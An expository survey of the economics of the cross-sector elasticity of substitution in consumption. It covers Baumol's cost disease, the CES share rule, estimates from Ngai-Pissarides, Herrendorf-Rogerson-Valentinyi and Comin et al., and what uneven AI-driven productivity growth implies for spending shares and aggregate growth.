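# Cross-sector elasticity of substitution in consumption and uneven AI productivity growth

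## How substitution between sectors decides where spending goes

The elasticity of substitution in consumption measures how readily people switch from one kind of good to another when relative prices change. Economists who study long-run growth use it to work out what happens when productivity rises faster in some parts of the economy than in others. Over the last two centuries, farms and factories became far more productive, while teaching and live music changed much less. Artificial intelligence may bring similar unevenness, since it can take over some kinds of work sooner than others. Goods that become easier to make also become cheaper relative to other goods. The elasticity largely determines whether households then spend a larger or smaller share of their budgets on them, and how much weight the fast-improving industries have in later growth.

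### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into two kinds of activity. In progressive sectors, innovation, new capital and large-scale production raise output per hour year after year. In stagnant sectors, which Baumol then called "nonprogressive", productivity rises only occasionally. The difference comes from whether labor is a means of making the product or, as in teaching and live performance, the product itself. Buyers of an air conditioner do not care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can cut those hours. A half-hour horn quintet, however, takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and critics and audiences would object to an attempt to use less.

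Wages link the two sectors. Suppose output per hour rises by 2 percent a year in factories and not at all in orchestras. Factories can raise wages by 2 percent a year without raising their prices. Orchestras must roughly match those raises or eventually lose their players, and because their output per hour hasn't grown, the cost of a concert also rises by about 2 percent a year. Baumol formalised this by assuming equal wages in both sectors, ignoring all costs except labour, and letting productivity in the progressive sector grow at a constant rate r. The cost per unit of stagnant output relative to progressive output then grows in proportion to e^(rt), without limit. This ratio does not depend on the path of money wages. If wages stood still, factory prices would fall instead.

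Where spending and labour go also depends on how demand responds to rising relative prices. Baumol worked out a case in which demand has an elasticity of one. The ratio of spending on the two outputs and the division of the workforce then stay fixed, while the quantity of stagnant output relative to progressive output falls towards zero. Baumol described this as a tendency for stagnant outputs to decline and perhaps vanish, which slightly overstates the result. With a constant labour force, the same number of musicians keep giving the same number of concerts, and only the ratio of concerts to progressive output falls.

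Baumol also considered an economy in which the outputs of the two sectors keep a fixed ratio because of subsidies, because buyers hardly respond to price, or because they want more of the stagnant service as they grow richer. Labour must then keep moving into the stagnant sector until, in the limit, nearly everybody works there. Baumol thought that retailing and higher education were moving in this direction. Rising costs had meanwhile nearly driven fine handmade pottery and the upkeep of stately houses out of the market.

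### The elasticity and the CES formula

A single parameter, the elasticity of substitution (σ), describes both of Baumol's cases and everything between them. It is the percentage change in the relative quantities people buy when relative prices change by 1 percent. If haircuts become 1 percent more expensive relative to shoes, and people buy 0.5 percent fewer haircuts relative to shoes in response, σ is 0.5. Bergstrom (2015), in *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution*, introduces the idea with a firm choosing between two inputs and says it is just as useful for describing consumer preferences.

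In general σ can differ from one combination of goods to another. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow explored in 1961 a family of formulas in which it is the same at all prices and quantities, and economists call these CES functions, for constant elasticity of substitution. For two goods in quantities c₁ and c₂ the formula is

C = [ω₁ c₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ω₂ c₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

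where C is an index of overall consumption and the weights ω₁ and ω₂ express how much people value each good. As σ approaches zero, people want the goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and more of one alone adds nothing. At σ = 1 the formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas function, in which the quantities multiply together, each with its weight as an exponent. When σ is very large the goods are nearly interchangeable.

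A sector's spending share is the fraction of total consumer spending, at current prices, that goes to it. Its real quantity is the amount people get, which statisticians measure by holding prices constant. If a household buys twice as many light bulbs at half the price, the real quantity doubles but spending stays the same.

### The share rule

With these definitions the effect of uneven productivity takes three steps to derive. The measure of productivity is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined; call it A₁ in sector 1 and A₂ in sector 2. Suppose both sectors pay the same wage and the same return on capital, and differ in nothing but TFP. A unit of good 1 then costs the price of a standard bundle of inputs divided by A₁, and a unit of good 2 costs the price of the same bundle divided by A₂. Competition holds prices to costs, so relative prices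 move inversely to relative productivity:

p₁/p₂ = A₂/A₁

Next comes demand. A consumer with CES preferences buys the goods in a ratio c₁/c₂ proportional to (p₁/p₂)^(−σ), which is the definition of σ in another form. Multiplying the quantity ratio by the price ratio gives the spending ratio, which is therefore proportional to (p₁/p₂)^(1−σ). Putting productivity in place of prices,

p₁c₁ / p₂c₂ = constant × (A₁/A₂)^(σ−1)

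If productivity in sector 1 rises tenfold relative to sector 2, the ratio of spending on sector 1 to spending on sector 2 changes by a factor of 10^(σ−1).

A price cut has two opposing effects on spending, because each unit brings in less money but people buy more units. If σ is 0.5, a 10 percent fall in relative price raises relative purchases by only about 5 percent, so relative spending falls by about 5 percent. If σ is above one, the extra purchases more than make up for the lower price, and relative spending rises. If σ is exactly one, the two effects cancel, and the split of spending between sectors stays the same however unevenly productivity grows.

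If a sector that takes 30 percent of consumer spending becomes ten times as productive while productivity elsewhere stays the same, its relative price falls by 90 percent. The ratio of spending on that sector to spending on everything else starts at 30/70, or about 0.43, and the rule multiplies it by 10^(σ−1).

| σ | Relative quantity bought | New spending ratio | New spending share |
|---|---|---|---|
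| 1.5 | 31.6 times as much | 1.36 | 58% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 0.43 | 30% |
| 0.85 | 7.1 times as much | 0.30 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.14 | 12% |
| 0 | unchanged | 0.04 | 4% |

Even at σ = 0.85, where people respond to the price cut by buying seven times as much of the cheaper good relative to everything else, the sector loses almost a quarter of its share of spending. The share also depends on the size of the productivity gain. At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold gain reduces it to 4 percent, the same as a tenfold gain at σ = 0.

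### Many sectors and the movement of labour

Ngai and Pissarides (2007), in *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth*, built this logic into a growth model with any number of sectors. One sector, which they label manufacturing, makes both a consumer good and the economy's capital equipment, while the others make only consumer goods. The sectors' production functions differ only in their TFP growth rates, and labour and capital move freely to wherever they earn most. Consumers have CES preferences with unit income elasticities, so when their total spending rises by 1 percent at unchanged prices, they buy 1 percent more of everything. Under these assumptions, only changes in relative prices can change spending shares.

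Because firms everywhere face the same wage and the same cost of capital, they all choose the same amount of capital per worker, and each worker produces output of the same market value. A consumption sector's share of employment is therefore its share of consumer spending multiplied by the fraction of national output that people consume. Labour follows spending. For any two consumption sectors i and j with TFP growth rates γᵢ and γⱼ, Ngai and Pissarides (who write ε for σ) obtain

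growth of (employment in i / employment in j) = (1 − σ)(γⱼ − γᵢ)

If σ is 0.5 and productivity grows 2 percentage points faster in one sector than in another, the ratio of employment in the slower sector to employment in the faster one grows by 1 percent a year and doubles in about seventy years. If σ is above one, workers move towards the faster sector instead.

The assumption of identical production functions is less restrictive than it looks. Ngai and Pissarides show in an appendix that relative employment still grows at (1 − σ) times the growth of relative prices when sectors differ in how heavily they use capital. Relative prices then also change as capital accumulates, with labour-intensive sectors becoming relatively more expensive even if TFP grows at the same rate everywhere.

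With more than two sectors, employment in some of them first rises and then falls. When people consume a constant fraction of output, a consumption sector's employment share grows at (1 − σ)(γ̄ − γᵢ), where γᵢ is the sector's TFP growth rate and γ̄ is the average across sectors, weighted by spending. With σ below one, a sector expands if its productivity grows more slowly than the average. But the average keeps falling, because spending shifts towards slow sectors and gives them more weight. A middling sector may therefore expand at first, then shrink once the average falls below its own growth rate.

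For example, suppose TFP grows at 3 percent a year in farming, 2 percent in consumer manufactures and 1 percent in services, with σ = 0.5 and starting spending shares of 60, 20 and 20 percent. Average TFP growth starts at 2.4 percent, so manufactures, at 2 percent, gain share. After about 110 years, farming and services each take 39 percent of spending, average TFP growth has fallen to 2 percent, and manufactures have peaked at a little over 22 percent. After that, both manufactures and farming lose share to services.

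Economic historians have found humps like this one. Ngai and Pissarides point out that Angus Maddison described a "shallow bell shape" for manufacturing employment in each of 16 rich countries. *Economic Growth and the Rise of Service Employment* (1980) reports that industry's share of employment rises until income reaches about $3,300 a head, in 1970 dollars, and then declines. The pattern is consistent with the price mechanism but doesn't prove it, because income and productivity rose together in all these countries.

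In the limit, the slowest sector takes all the labour that produces for consumers, but output in the other sectors need not shrink, because their productivity rises faster than their employment shares fall. In the example, average TFP growth eventually approaches 1 percent. Farming's employment share then falls by 1 percent a year while farm TFP rises by 3 percent, so farm output relative to the labour force still grows by about 2 percent a year, before counting any gain from extra capital. Ngai and Pissarides show that this pattern holds whenever σ is one or less and productivity is not falling. They also show that the economy as a whole can grow steadily during this shift.

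Employment in the sectors with fast productivity growth also doesn't shrink to zero when firms buy from one another. In the 1990 American data that Ngai and Pissarides cite, 48 percent of output went to other businesses as intermediate goods and 43 percent went to final consumers. If firms spend fixed shares of their budgets on the different intermediate goods, the share of employment used to produce each of those goods stays constant, whatever consumers buy.

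When σ is above one, a slow sector can contract in absolute terms until it disappears. Ngai and Pissarides expect elasticities that high between close substitutes, such as typewriters and electronic word processors. Buyers didn't need both, so they stopped buying typewriters. Baumol had noticed something similar in the arts, where the mass media produced close substitutes for live performance at far higher productivity. The size of σ depends on how finely one divides the economy. Labour can move towards the fast-improving product within a narrow group of close substitutes while also leaving the group as a whole for sectors that meet different needs.

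### Why Ngai and Pissarides take σ to be below one

For broad sectors, the direction of the model's predictions depends on σ being below one. In their 2007 article, Ngai and Pissarides rely on earlier evidence about real and nominal shares (nominal shares are shares of spending at current prices) rather than estimating σ. In their model, the ratio of real consumption between two sectors changes at σ times the gap in TFP growth, and the ratio of nominal consumption changes in the opposite direction at (1 − σ) times the gap. A small σ therefore means large changes in spending and small changes in quantities. Irving Kravis, Alan Heston and Robert Summers reported this pattern in 1983, and also found that relative prices reflected differences in productivity growth.

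Heston and Summers (1992), in *Measuring Final Product Services for International Comparisons*, returned to the question with price surveys from 1970, 1975 and 1980. They valued each country's services at a common set of international prices and found that, contrary to the usual belief, services do not take a larger share of output in richer countries. The share seemed to have risen slightly over time, though they were less sure of that. Services tend to be more expensive relative to goods in rich countries, so we would expect a flat real share if people barely respond to the price, or if they respond substantially but also want more services because they are richer.

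In the 2004 working-paper version of their article, Ngai and Pissarides made a more direct check by plotting employment growth against price growth for 13 American consumption industries between 1977 and 2001. They found the upward slope that a σ below one implies, but called its size only indicative because employment and prices influence each other. The published article omits the plot. The working paper also simulates American employment since 1869, using values of σ that Ngai and Pissarides chose rather than estimated. Agriculture's share of employment fell by 46 percentage points between 1870 and 2000, compared with 32 points in the simulation with σ at 0.3 and 38 points with σ at 0.1. They concluded that the decline in agricultural employment may need some further explanation.

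Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013), in *Growth and Structural Transformation*, point out that with CES preferences and σ between zero and one, real and nominal shares must move in opposite directions. If manufactured goods become cheaper relative to services, people buy more of them relative to services but spend relatively less on them. In the data, agriculture and manufacturing have declined relative to services in both real and nominal terms. No value of σ can reproduce this if every income elasticity is one.

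The natural remedy is to combine the price effect, the change in spending shares that comes from relative prices, with an income effect, the change that comes from people growing richer. Economists call preferences non-homothetic when spending shares change with income even if prices do not. Income effects alone cannot explain the changes in shares either. In the model of Piyabha Kongsamut, Sergio Rebelo and Danyang Xie (2001), which Herrendorf and colleagues treat as the opposite extreme, only income matters and the relative prices of consumer goods stay constant. Real and nominal shares would then move identically, but in practice they do not. Measuring σ therefore requires dividing the historical rise of services between the two effects.

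## What the estimates measure and why they disagree

Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013), in *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, obtained two very different estimates of σ from the same national accounts. They studied American consumption between 1947 and 2010 in three sectors: agriculture, manufacturing and services. They estimated σ at 0.85 when they defined the sectors by what households buy, and at 0.002 when they defined them by which industries contributed the work and capital.

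To separate price effects from income effects, Herrendorf and colleagues replaced the quantities of food and services in the CES formula, c, with c + c̄, where c̄ is a constant. A negative constant for food acts as a subsistence requirement, which the household must meet before further food adds to its welfare. A positive constant for services acts like a free supply, perhaps from cooking and childcare at home, so that poor households buy few services in the market. Manufacturing has no constant. If E is total consumer spending, sector i's share of it is

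sᵢ = [ωᵢpᵢ^(1−σ) / Σⱼ ωⱼpⱼ^(1−σ)] × (1 + Σⱼ pⱼc̄ⱼ/E) − pᵢc̄ᵢ/E

The expression in square brackets is the share that CES preferences alone would give. The other terms capture the income effect and shrink as spending grows relative to the constants. If both constants are zero, the share changes only with relative prices, as in Ngai and Pissarides.

### Sectors as households see them

The final-expenditure definition assigns the whole of each purchase to one sector. Groceries count as agriculture, clothes as manufacturing, and flights and restaurant meals as services. The estimate of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.06, and a version with σ fixed at one fits the data almost as well. Dropping the constants raises σ only to 0.89 but makes the fit much worse. The typical error in the predicted share of food grows from 0.4 to 4 percentage points, and in the share of services from 1 to 6. Without the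 constants, the model can't explain why people bought more services relative to food over these decades even though services became relatively more expensive.

With the constants present, σ is no longer the elasticity of substitution between sectors. In 1947 the constant for services was about one and a half times the quantity of services that households bought. σ governs how the sum of the two responds to prices, and because the constant is fixed, a 1 percent fall in the sum means a fall of about 2.5 percent in purchases. For food, a subsistence requirement is subtracted from purchases instead. It made up 81 percent of food purchases in 1947, so a 1 percent fall in the remainder reduces the total by only about 0.2 percent. The estimates imply that a 1 percent rise in the price of services, at a constant standard of living, lowered purchases of services relative to manufactured goods by about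 1.1 percent in 1947 and 0.9 percent in 2010. Both figures differ from the estimated σ of 0.85, and the 1947 figure is above one.

Herrendorf and colleagues also ran the estimated model with one force at a time. When they held relative prices at their 1947 values and let total spending rise as it did, the model reproduced most of the change in shares and slightly overstated the rise of services. When they held total spending fixed and let prices change as they did, the shares moved in the opposite direction from the data. This price effect includes the loss of purchasing power when services become more expensive, and poorer households cut services before food. In final expenditure, income growth therefore drove the rise of services, and price changes slowed it. The simple share rule with a value of 0.85 predicts that a rise in the relative price of services increases their share, but in the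 model that produced the 0.85 estimate, the price changes reduce it.

Some of the measured rise in service prices may be unmeasured improvement in quality. Herrendorf and colleagues corrected for this using the Boskin commission's 1996 estimates of bias in the US consumer price index, which raised σ from 0.85 to 0.90. When they treated government services as something households take as given rather than buy, σ fell to 0.80. Neither change affects the conclusion about income.

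### Sectors as industries see them

The value-added definition splits each purchase among the industries that contributed to it. A cotton shirt counts entirely as manufacturing in final expenditure, but in value added it is part agriculture (the raw cotton), part manufacturing (the processing) and part services (the retailing). To make the split, Herrendorf and colleagues first moved distribution costs, which are about 45 percent of the price of food in a supermarket, from goods to services. They then used input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, to trace the rest of each purchase to the industries that contributed to it.

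Under this definition, the quantity of manufacturing relative to services hardly changed in six decades, although their relative price changed a great deal. The estimate of σ is therefore 0.002, which Herrendorf and colleagues could not distinguish statistically from zero. Income effects remain but matter less. Setting σ to zero and removing the income terms roughly doubles the model's typical errors, but it still follows the historical shares reasonably well. Price changes now push shares in the direction they actually went, though they cannot explain the whole movement.

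Herrendorf and colleagues explain the gap between the two estimates using the example of supermarket food and restaurant meals, which a family can easily substitute for each other. When consumption is measured as final expenditure, this counts as substitution between agriculture and services, which raises σ. When it is measured as value added, the farm's contribution to either meal counts as agriculture, and the work of shop assistants, cooks and waiters counts as services, so much of the substitution takes place within sectors. The income effect is also weaker in value added, because agricultural value added goes into both groceries, which are a necessity, and restaurant meals, which are more of a luxury.

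In the limiting case of this argument, every final good needs farm, factory and service inputs in fixed proportions, and the proportions are the same for all goods. σ in value added is then zero, however readily households switch between the goods. The American data come close to fixed proportions, but the proportions differ between goods. Services have a weight of 0.62 in producing both food and manufactured goods, against 0.90 in producing final services. A σ of exactly zero is therefore an approximation. Even if σ were zero, people could still substitute within the broad sectors. Someone who goes to the cinema instead of a football match, for example, still uses a building and the work of entertainers.

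A value of σ estimated under one definition does not belong in a model built on the other, because "productivity" means different things in the two. Suppose that supermarkets learn to run with half the staff. Under the value-added definition, this is a productivity gain in services, but under the final-expenditure definition it counts as a gain in agriculture, because it makes groceries cheaper and groceries are classed as agriculture. Most growth models describe what industries produce from their own labour and capital, which is value added, so they need a value-added σ. A modeller who prefers the final-expenditure σ must also model the chain of inputs behind each purchase. The choice matters because, in the earlier example of a tenfold productivity gain, the share of spending the sector keeps is more than five times as large with σ at 0.85 as with σ at zero.

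### The dispute over investment

Francisco Buera and Joseph Kaboski asked in 2009 whether the same kind of model could match American value-added data from 1870 to 2000. They too found that a low σ fits best, but they concluded that the model fails for the later decades. The relative price and relative share of services both rose after 1960, when the constant for services had lost nearly all its influence.

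Herrendorf and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to how the studies treat investment. Value-added data cover everything an industry produces, including the machines, buildings and software that firms buy as capital, which a study of consumption has to exclude. Buera and Kaboski followed the usual practice of assuming that all investment comes from manufacturing. But from 1999 onwards, total investment exceeded the entire value added of American manufacturing as the official statistics define it. (Buera and Kaboski avoided this contradiction by defining manufacturing more broadly.) Investment also shifted from about two-thirds manufacturing and one-third services in 1947 to roughly half and half in 2010. Subtracting all investment from manufacturing therefore removes too much, and increasingly so, which makes consumption appear to shift towards services faster than it did. The two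 studies also differ in their periods and price data, so investment may not account for the whole disagreement.

### Income effects that do not fade

Constants like c̄ have a built-in limitation: as people grow richer, the income effect disappears. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, which *Econometrica* published in 2021, found no sign of this in the data. Among both rich and poor households, and rich and poor countries, spending moves towards services at a fairly steady rate as income rises. They therefore used a version of CES preferences in which the ratio of spending on sector i to spending on manufacturing is

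constant × (pᵢ/pₘ)^(1−σ) × C^((1−σ)(eᵢ−1))

where C is an index of real consumption and eᵢ measures how strongly demand for sector i responds to income, with manufacturing set at one. The price term is the familiar share rule. The income term keeps working at any level of wealth, and σ is again the true elasticity of substitution.

Comin and colleagues estimated this formula on surveys of American households from 1999 to 2010 and on data from 39 countries since the Second World War. In the household data, local shocks could move prices and demand together, so they used price movements in other regions to isolate the common trend.

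| Data | Measure and sectors | σ |
|---|---|---|
| US households | Final expenditure, three sectors | 0.20–0.33 |
| US households | Final expenditure, housing separate | 0.17–0.23 |
| US households | Value added, three sectors | 0.30–0.52 |
| 39 countries | Employment, three sectors | 0.50–0.57 |
| 39 countries | Value added, three sectors | 0.3–0.4 |
| 39 countries | Employment, nine sectors | 0.10 |

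All of these estimates are below one, but those based on final expenditure and those based on value added no longer differ widely. For households, the value-added estimates are if anything slightly higher. The difference between 0.85 and 0.002 must therefore be partly due to the form of the income effect or the reliance on a single country's history, as well as to the definition of a sector.

The cross-country figures are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval around 0.57 runs from 0.32 to 0.69. The method also compares the other sectors with a base sector. In principle the choice of base should make no difference, but the estimate falls to 0.33 when the base is agriculture or services instead of manufacturing.

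With lasting income effects, real and nominal shares can move together even though σ is below one. The model with these effects yields a correlation of 0.71 between the real and nominal ratios of services to manufacturing, compared with 0.87 in the data. It explains 29 percent of the variation in employment shares within countries, while a model with fading constants explains 14 percent.

In these estimates, income matters more than prices. Within countries, price effects account for 2 percent of the predicted change in farm employment and 27 percent of the change in service employment, both measured relative to manufacturing. In the richer countries of the OECD, the figures are 13 and 36 percent. Timo Boppart's 2014 study of American services attributed about equal shares to prices and income. Comin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Boppart's formula, in which the price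 elasticity declines as the economy grows. When they applied both formulas to artificial data, prices explained four times as much of the variation under Boppart's as under theirs. But they had generated the data from their own formula, so the test is stronger evidence that the choice of formula matters than that either formula is right.

### Substitution within services

Services now make up about four-fifths of American value added, so substitution among services may matter more for future growth than substitution between goods and services. *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022) divides service industries into a progressive group, with productivity growth above the average for services, and a stagnant group, with productivity growth below it. In its model, households substitute between goods and services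 as a whole with one elasticity, and between the two groups of services with another.

Fitting the model to American value added from 1947 to 2019 gave a σ of 0.269 between goods and services and 1.029 between progressive and stagnant services. The second figure comes from a change in the pattern around 1970. Until then, the price of stagnant services and total spending on them both rose relative to progressive services. Afterwards, their relative price rose faster, but relative spending on them levelled off. If σ between the two groups were below one, the faster price rise should have pushed relative spending up faster too. The pattern makes sense if people want more stagnant services as they grow richer but also switch away from them as they become more expensive.

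The evidence that σ exceeds one within services is weaker than the headline estimate suggests. Duernecker and colleagues report that a version of their model with σ set to exactly one fits the national data almost as well. They prefer the higher value because household surveys from 1999 to 2015 gave estimates of 1.23 to 1.51 within services, and 0.46 to 0.61 between goods and services. When they divided services into six ordinary categories, such as transport, finance and business services, and gave each its own elasticity parameter, all the parameters lay between zero and one.

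Finer divisions do not always raise σ, although the earlier case of typewriters and word processors might suggest that they do. Moving from three sectors to nine lowered the cross-country estimate of Comin and colleagues, and splitting services in two gave a higher elasticity than splitting them in six. Where the dividing lines fall seems to matter as much as how many there are.

Baumol's cost disease is the slowing of aggregate productivity growth as production moves into stagnant services, and its future depends partly on σ within services. Duernecker and colleagues prove that if this σ is above one, stagnant services can take over the economy only if their productivity grows faster than some positive threshold. Below that threshold, people switch away from them so strongly that their share eventually falls to zero.

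If the trends of 1999–2019 continue, their model projects labour productivity growth of 0.81 percent a year in 2019–2039 and 0.74 percent in 2069–2089. If productivity in stagnant services stops growing, the figures are 0.73 and 0.65 percent. The decline is slow partly because goods have already fallen from 45 to 20 percent of value added, which leaves less to move into services. The version with six categories ends at nearly the same growth rate, 0.73 percent instead of 0.74, so the projection doesn't depend much on σ within services being above one. It may depend on the country, since Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) expect the drag on growth to fade quickly in the United States but not in Europe, where certain stagnant services are expanding strongly.

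### Where AI would draw the line

Most of these estimates measure substitution between goods and services, but AI is likely to raise productivity in some services more than in others. The split between progressive and stagnant services is more relevant, though it is based on industries' past productivity growth. In a 2017 presentation of an earlier version of the work, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi placed education, health care, real estate, and hotels and restaurants in the stagnant group. AI could change teaching or medical diagnosis a good deal but hotel cleaning very little, even though all three are in that group.

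None of these studies measures σ between services that AI makes much cheaper and services that it does not. If people substitute between them as they do between progressive and stagnant services, σ is near one and changes in relative prices will have little effect on spending shares. If people substitute between them more as they do between goods and services as a whole, the estimate of 0.269 is the better guide, and spending will shift towards whatever AI leaves expensive. A direct estimate would need prices and spending for industries grouped by how much of their work AI can do, over a period long enough for AI to have changed their relative prices.

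## How uneven productivity growth limits aggregate growth

A sector's share of spending determines how much its productivity gains add to aggregate output. If a sector accounts for 30 percent of spending, a 1 percent productivity gain there raises aggregate output by about 0.3 percent. When σ is below one, the sector's share shrinks as its productivity rises, so each further 1 percent gain adds less than the one before. Economists use the term "Baumol effect" for the change in aggregate growth caused by shifting shares. The effect is negative when σ is below one and positive when σ is above one.

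### Output after a large gain

The size of the effect is easiest to work out in an economy with two sectors, no capital and a single wage. Sector 1 starts with a share s of spending and becomes g times as productive, while sector 2 stays as it was. If we set the wage and both initial prices at 1, the price of good 1 falls to 1/g and the price of good 2 stays at 1. With CES preferences, the cheapest way to buy one unit of the consumption index C then costs

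P = [s·g^(σ−1) + 1 − s]^(1/(1−σ))

Total income is the same as before, so people can buy 1/P times as much as they used to. If workers move freely between the sectors, real output is therefore multiplied by

[s·g^(σ−1) + 1 − s]^(−1/(1−σ))

As σ approaches one, this expression approaches g^s. The table applies the full expression to the earlier example of a sector with 30 percent of spending. The last column is the ceiling, (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)), which output approaches as g grows without limit.

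| σ | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.98 | 7.94 | none |
| 0.85 | 1.84 | 2.95 | 4.20 | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 2.04 |
| 0 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Output has a ceiling at σ = 0 because people want the two goods in fixed proportions. Once good 1 takes almost no labour to make, the only benefit is that its former workers, who were 30 percent of the workforce, can produce good 2. This raises output by a factor of 1/0.7.

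Herrendorf and colleagues' two estimates of σ, 0.85 and roughly zero, imply fairly similar increases in output for a tenfold productivity gain but very different ones for a thousandfold gain. At σ = 0.85, output can grow to at most 10.8 times its original level, but this limit is of little practical use because output approaches it so slowly that even a millionfold gain multiplies output by only 7.6.

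The ceiling also rises with the improving sector's share of spending. At σ = 0.5, it is 2.04 if that share is 30 percent and 11.1 if it is 70 percent. At the 70 percent share, a tenfold productivity gain in the sector multiplies output by 3.7, more than any gain could at the 30 percent share.

### Why small gains hardly trigger the effect

For modest gains, economists often use a first-order estimate, which adds up the sectors' productivity gains weighted by their initial shares. Hulten's theorem justifies this for small changes. In the two-sector example, the estimate of the change in the logarithm of output is s·ln g. It is exact if σ is one, because shares then stay constant. Otherwise the largest correction is the Baumol effect, which for small gains is about

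½(σ − 1)·s(1 − s)·(ln g)²

Forecasting the effect of a small productivity gain doesn't require a very precise estimate of σ. If productivity in the 30 percent sector rises by 20 percent, the first-order estimate is that output rises by 5.6 percent. With σ at 0.5, output rises by 5.4 percent, and even with σ at 0, it rises by 5.3 percent.

The correction grows with the square of ln g, so it quickly becomes important as gains get larger, but the approximation also becomes inaccurate. At σ = 0, the approximation gives a 1.14-fold increase in output for a tenfold gain, when the correct figure is 1.37. With many sectors, s(1 − s)(ln g)² becomes the spending-weighted variance of the sectors' log gains. If productivity rises by the same proportion in every sector, this variance is zero and there is no Baumol effect.

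The same curvature makes losses worse. If productivity in the 30 percent sector fell to a tenth of its initial level, output would fall by 50 percent according to the first-order estimate, but by 63 percent at σ = 0.5, because people would have to spend a growing share of their income on the increasingly scarce good. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) found in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that nonlinearities of this general kind almost triple the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

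### When workers stay in the improving sector

Growth slows as workers move to stagnant sectors, but it would be even slower if they stayed where productivity is rising. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) prove this in the *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*. They show that keeping workers in place changes prices so much that aggregate productivity grows more slowly. They also point out that a common way of breaking down labour productivity growth omits changes in relative prices. This breakdown can make the movement of workers look harmful, because it adds the growth within each industry to a term for workers moving between industries, and that term tends to be negative in historical data.

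The tenfold gain with σ at 0.5 shows how this happens.

| After a tenfold gain in sector 1 | Workers move | Workers stay |
|---|---|---|
| Output of good 1 | 4.0 times | 10 times |
| Output of good 2 | 1.26 times | unchanged |
| Fall in relative price of good 1 | 90% | 99% |
| Sector 1's share of spending | 12% | 4% |
| Total output at initial prices | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |
| Real output (consumption index) | 1.58 times | 1.37 times |

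The economy with immobile workers seems to produce far more when output is valued at the initial prices. But people would prefer somewhat less of good 1 and more of good 2, and they will buy ten times as much of good 1 only if it becomes extremely cheap. Workers in the improving sector also earn a tenth as much as workers elsewhere, so they have a strong reason to leave if they can. When they leave, the benefit of the productivity gain spreads to the sector that did not improve.

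With labour fixed, the ceiling falls to (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)). For a 30 percent sector this is 1.43 at σ = 0.5, compared with 2.04 when workers can move. The ceiling with mobile workers is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which is how much output of good 2 would rise if everyone worked in that sector. At σ = 0 the fixed-labour ceiling is one, so output does not rise at all, because people have no use for more of good 1 without more of good 2. For a given productivity gain, mobility matters less the closer σ is to one. At σ = 0.85, a tenfold gain multiplies output by 1.82 with immobile workers and 1.84 with mobile ones.

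Filippucci and colleagues acknowledge that the result is self-evident in a model where markets allocate workers efficiently, since interfering with that allocation can only do harm. The result would not necessarily hold if, for example, an industry's productivity grew faster because more people worked in it. But they cite a 2022 model by Herrendorf and Valentinyi that includes imperfect competition and technological progress that responds to economic incentives. In that model, moving workers towards less productive sectors can still raise aggregate productivity.

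### Whether growth falls towards zero

Baumol concluded in 1967 that growth would eventually stop if society tried to keep the outputs of the two sectors in a fixed ratio. In his model, which has no capital, the growth rate of total output with a constant workforce is

r / (1 + K·e^(rt))

where r is productivity growth in the progressive sector and K is the initial ratio of workers in the stagnant sector to workers in the progressive one. If r is 2 percent and the workforce starts out evenly divided, output grows by 1 percent a year at first, 0.54 percent after fifty years and 0.24 percent after a century.

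In an economy without capital, aggregate growth tends to zero at any σ below one, not just under fixed proportions (σ = 0), but only if productivity in the stagnant sector never rises. If it rises by 0.5 percent a year, aggregate growth tends to 0.5 percent.

Ngai and Pissarides reached a different conclusion, which they attribute to including capital. In their model, total output, consumption and capital per person can all grow at the same constant rate even as labour moves into the sector with the slowest productivity growth. This rate is γₘ/(1 − α), where γₘ is TFP growth in manufacturing and α is capital's share of income. They call this a balanced growth path, whereas Baumol used "balanced growth" to mean that the outputs of the two sectors grow equally fast.

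Growth continues because manufacturing makes the capital equipment. A fixed fraction of the workforce keeps making machines however much consumers spend on services, and progress in manufacturing makes those machines ever cheaper. Every sector, including the stagnant one, can then give its workers more capital each year. Baumol's orchestras had no capital, so progress in manufacturing could not help them this way.

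This argument requires steady progress in the production of capital goods. When Ngai and Pissarides let several sectors make different kinds of capital, they found that uneven productivity growth again limits aggregate growth if the elasticity of substitution between those kinds is below one. Labour within the capital-producing industries moves towards the one with the slowest progress, and the growth of the whole economy eventually depends on that industry. Services supplied about half the value of American investment by 2010, so it is a strong assumption that capital comes entirely from a progressive sector.

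The balanced growth path also requires an intertemporal elasticity of substitution of one. This elasticity measures how readily households shift consumption between years when the interest rate changes. In the model, the interest rate measured in consumption goods falls as spending moves to slow sectors. With an elasticity of one, the effects of this fall on saving cancel out, so households still consume a constant fraction of their wealth. Ngai and Pissarides show that even with another value, the economy approaches the same long-run growth rate and its growth stays close to that rate along the way.

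The choice of units makes more difference to the dispute. Ngai and Pissarides divide the value of output by the price of manufactured goods, so their constant growth rate describes how many manufactured goods the economy's output could buy. People also consume services, which become more expensive relative to manufactures. Measured in the whole bundle of goods that people consume, consumption per person grows at

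γ̄ + α·γₘ/(1 − α)

where γ̄ is average TFP growth weighted by spending. With σ below one, γ̄ falls over time, and growth falls with it.

In the earlier example, TFP grew by 3 percent a year in farming, 2 percent in manufactures and 1 percent in services. If capital's share of income is one-third, output measured in manufactured goods grows by a steady 3 percent a year. Consumption measured in the bundle grows by 3.4 percent at first, 3.0 percent after about 110 years and 2 percent in the long run. Even if TFP in services did not grow at all, long-run growth would be 1 percent because capital accumulates. Growth therefore slows, as Baumol argued, at least in units that reflect what people consume, but it need not fall to zero.

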